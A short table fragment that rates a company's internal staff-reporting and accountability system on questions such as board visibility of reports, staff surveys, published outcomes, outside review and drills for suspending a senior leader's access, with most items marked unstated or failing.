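| Do directors regularly see what staff have reported? | The last two updates to the board | Unstated | Meets, for the RSP |
| Does the company measure whether staff know and trust the system? | Survey results by department | Unstated | Unstated; promises monitoring but names no measures |
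| Does it publish outcomes? | The latest annual figures | Fails | Fails |
| Does an outsider test the system? | The reviewer's contract and full report | Unstated | Partly; promised external reviews in December 2025 |
| Has security practised suspending a senior leader's access? | Times and failures from the last exercise | Unstated | Unstated |
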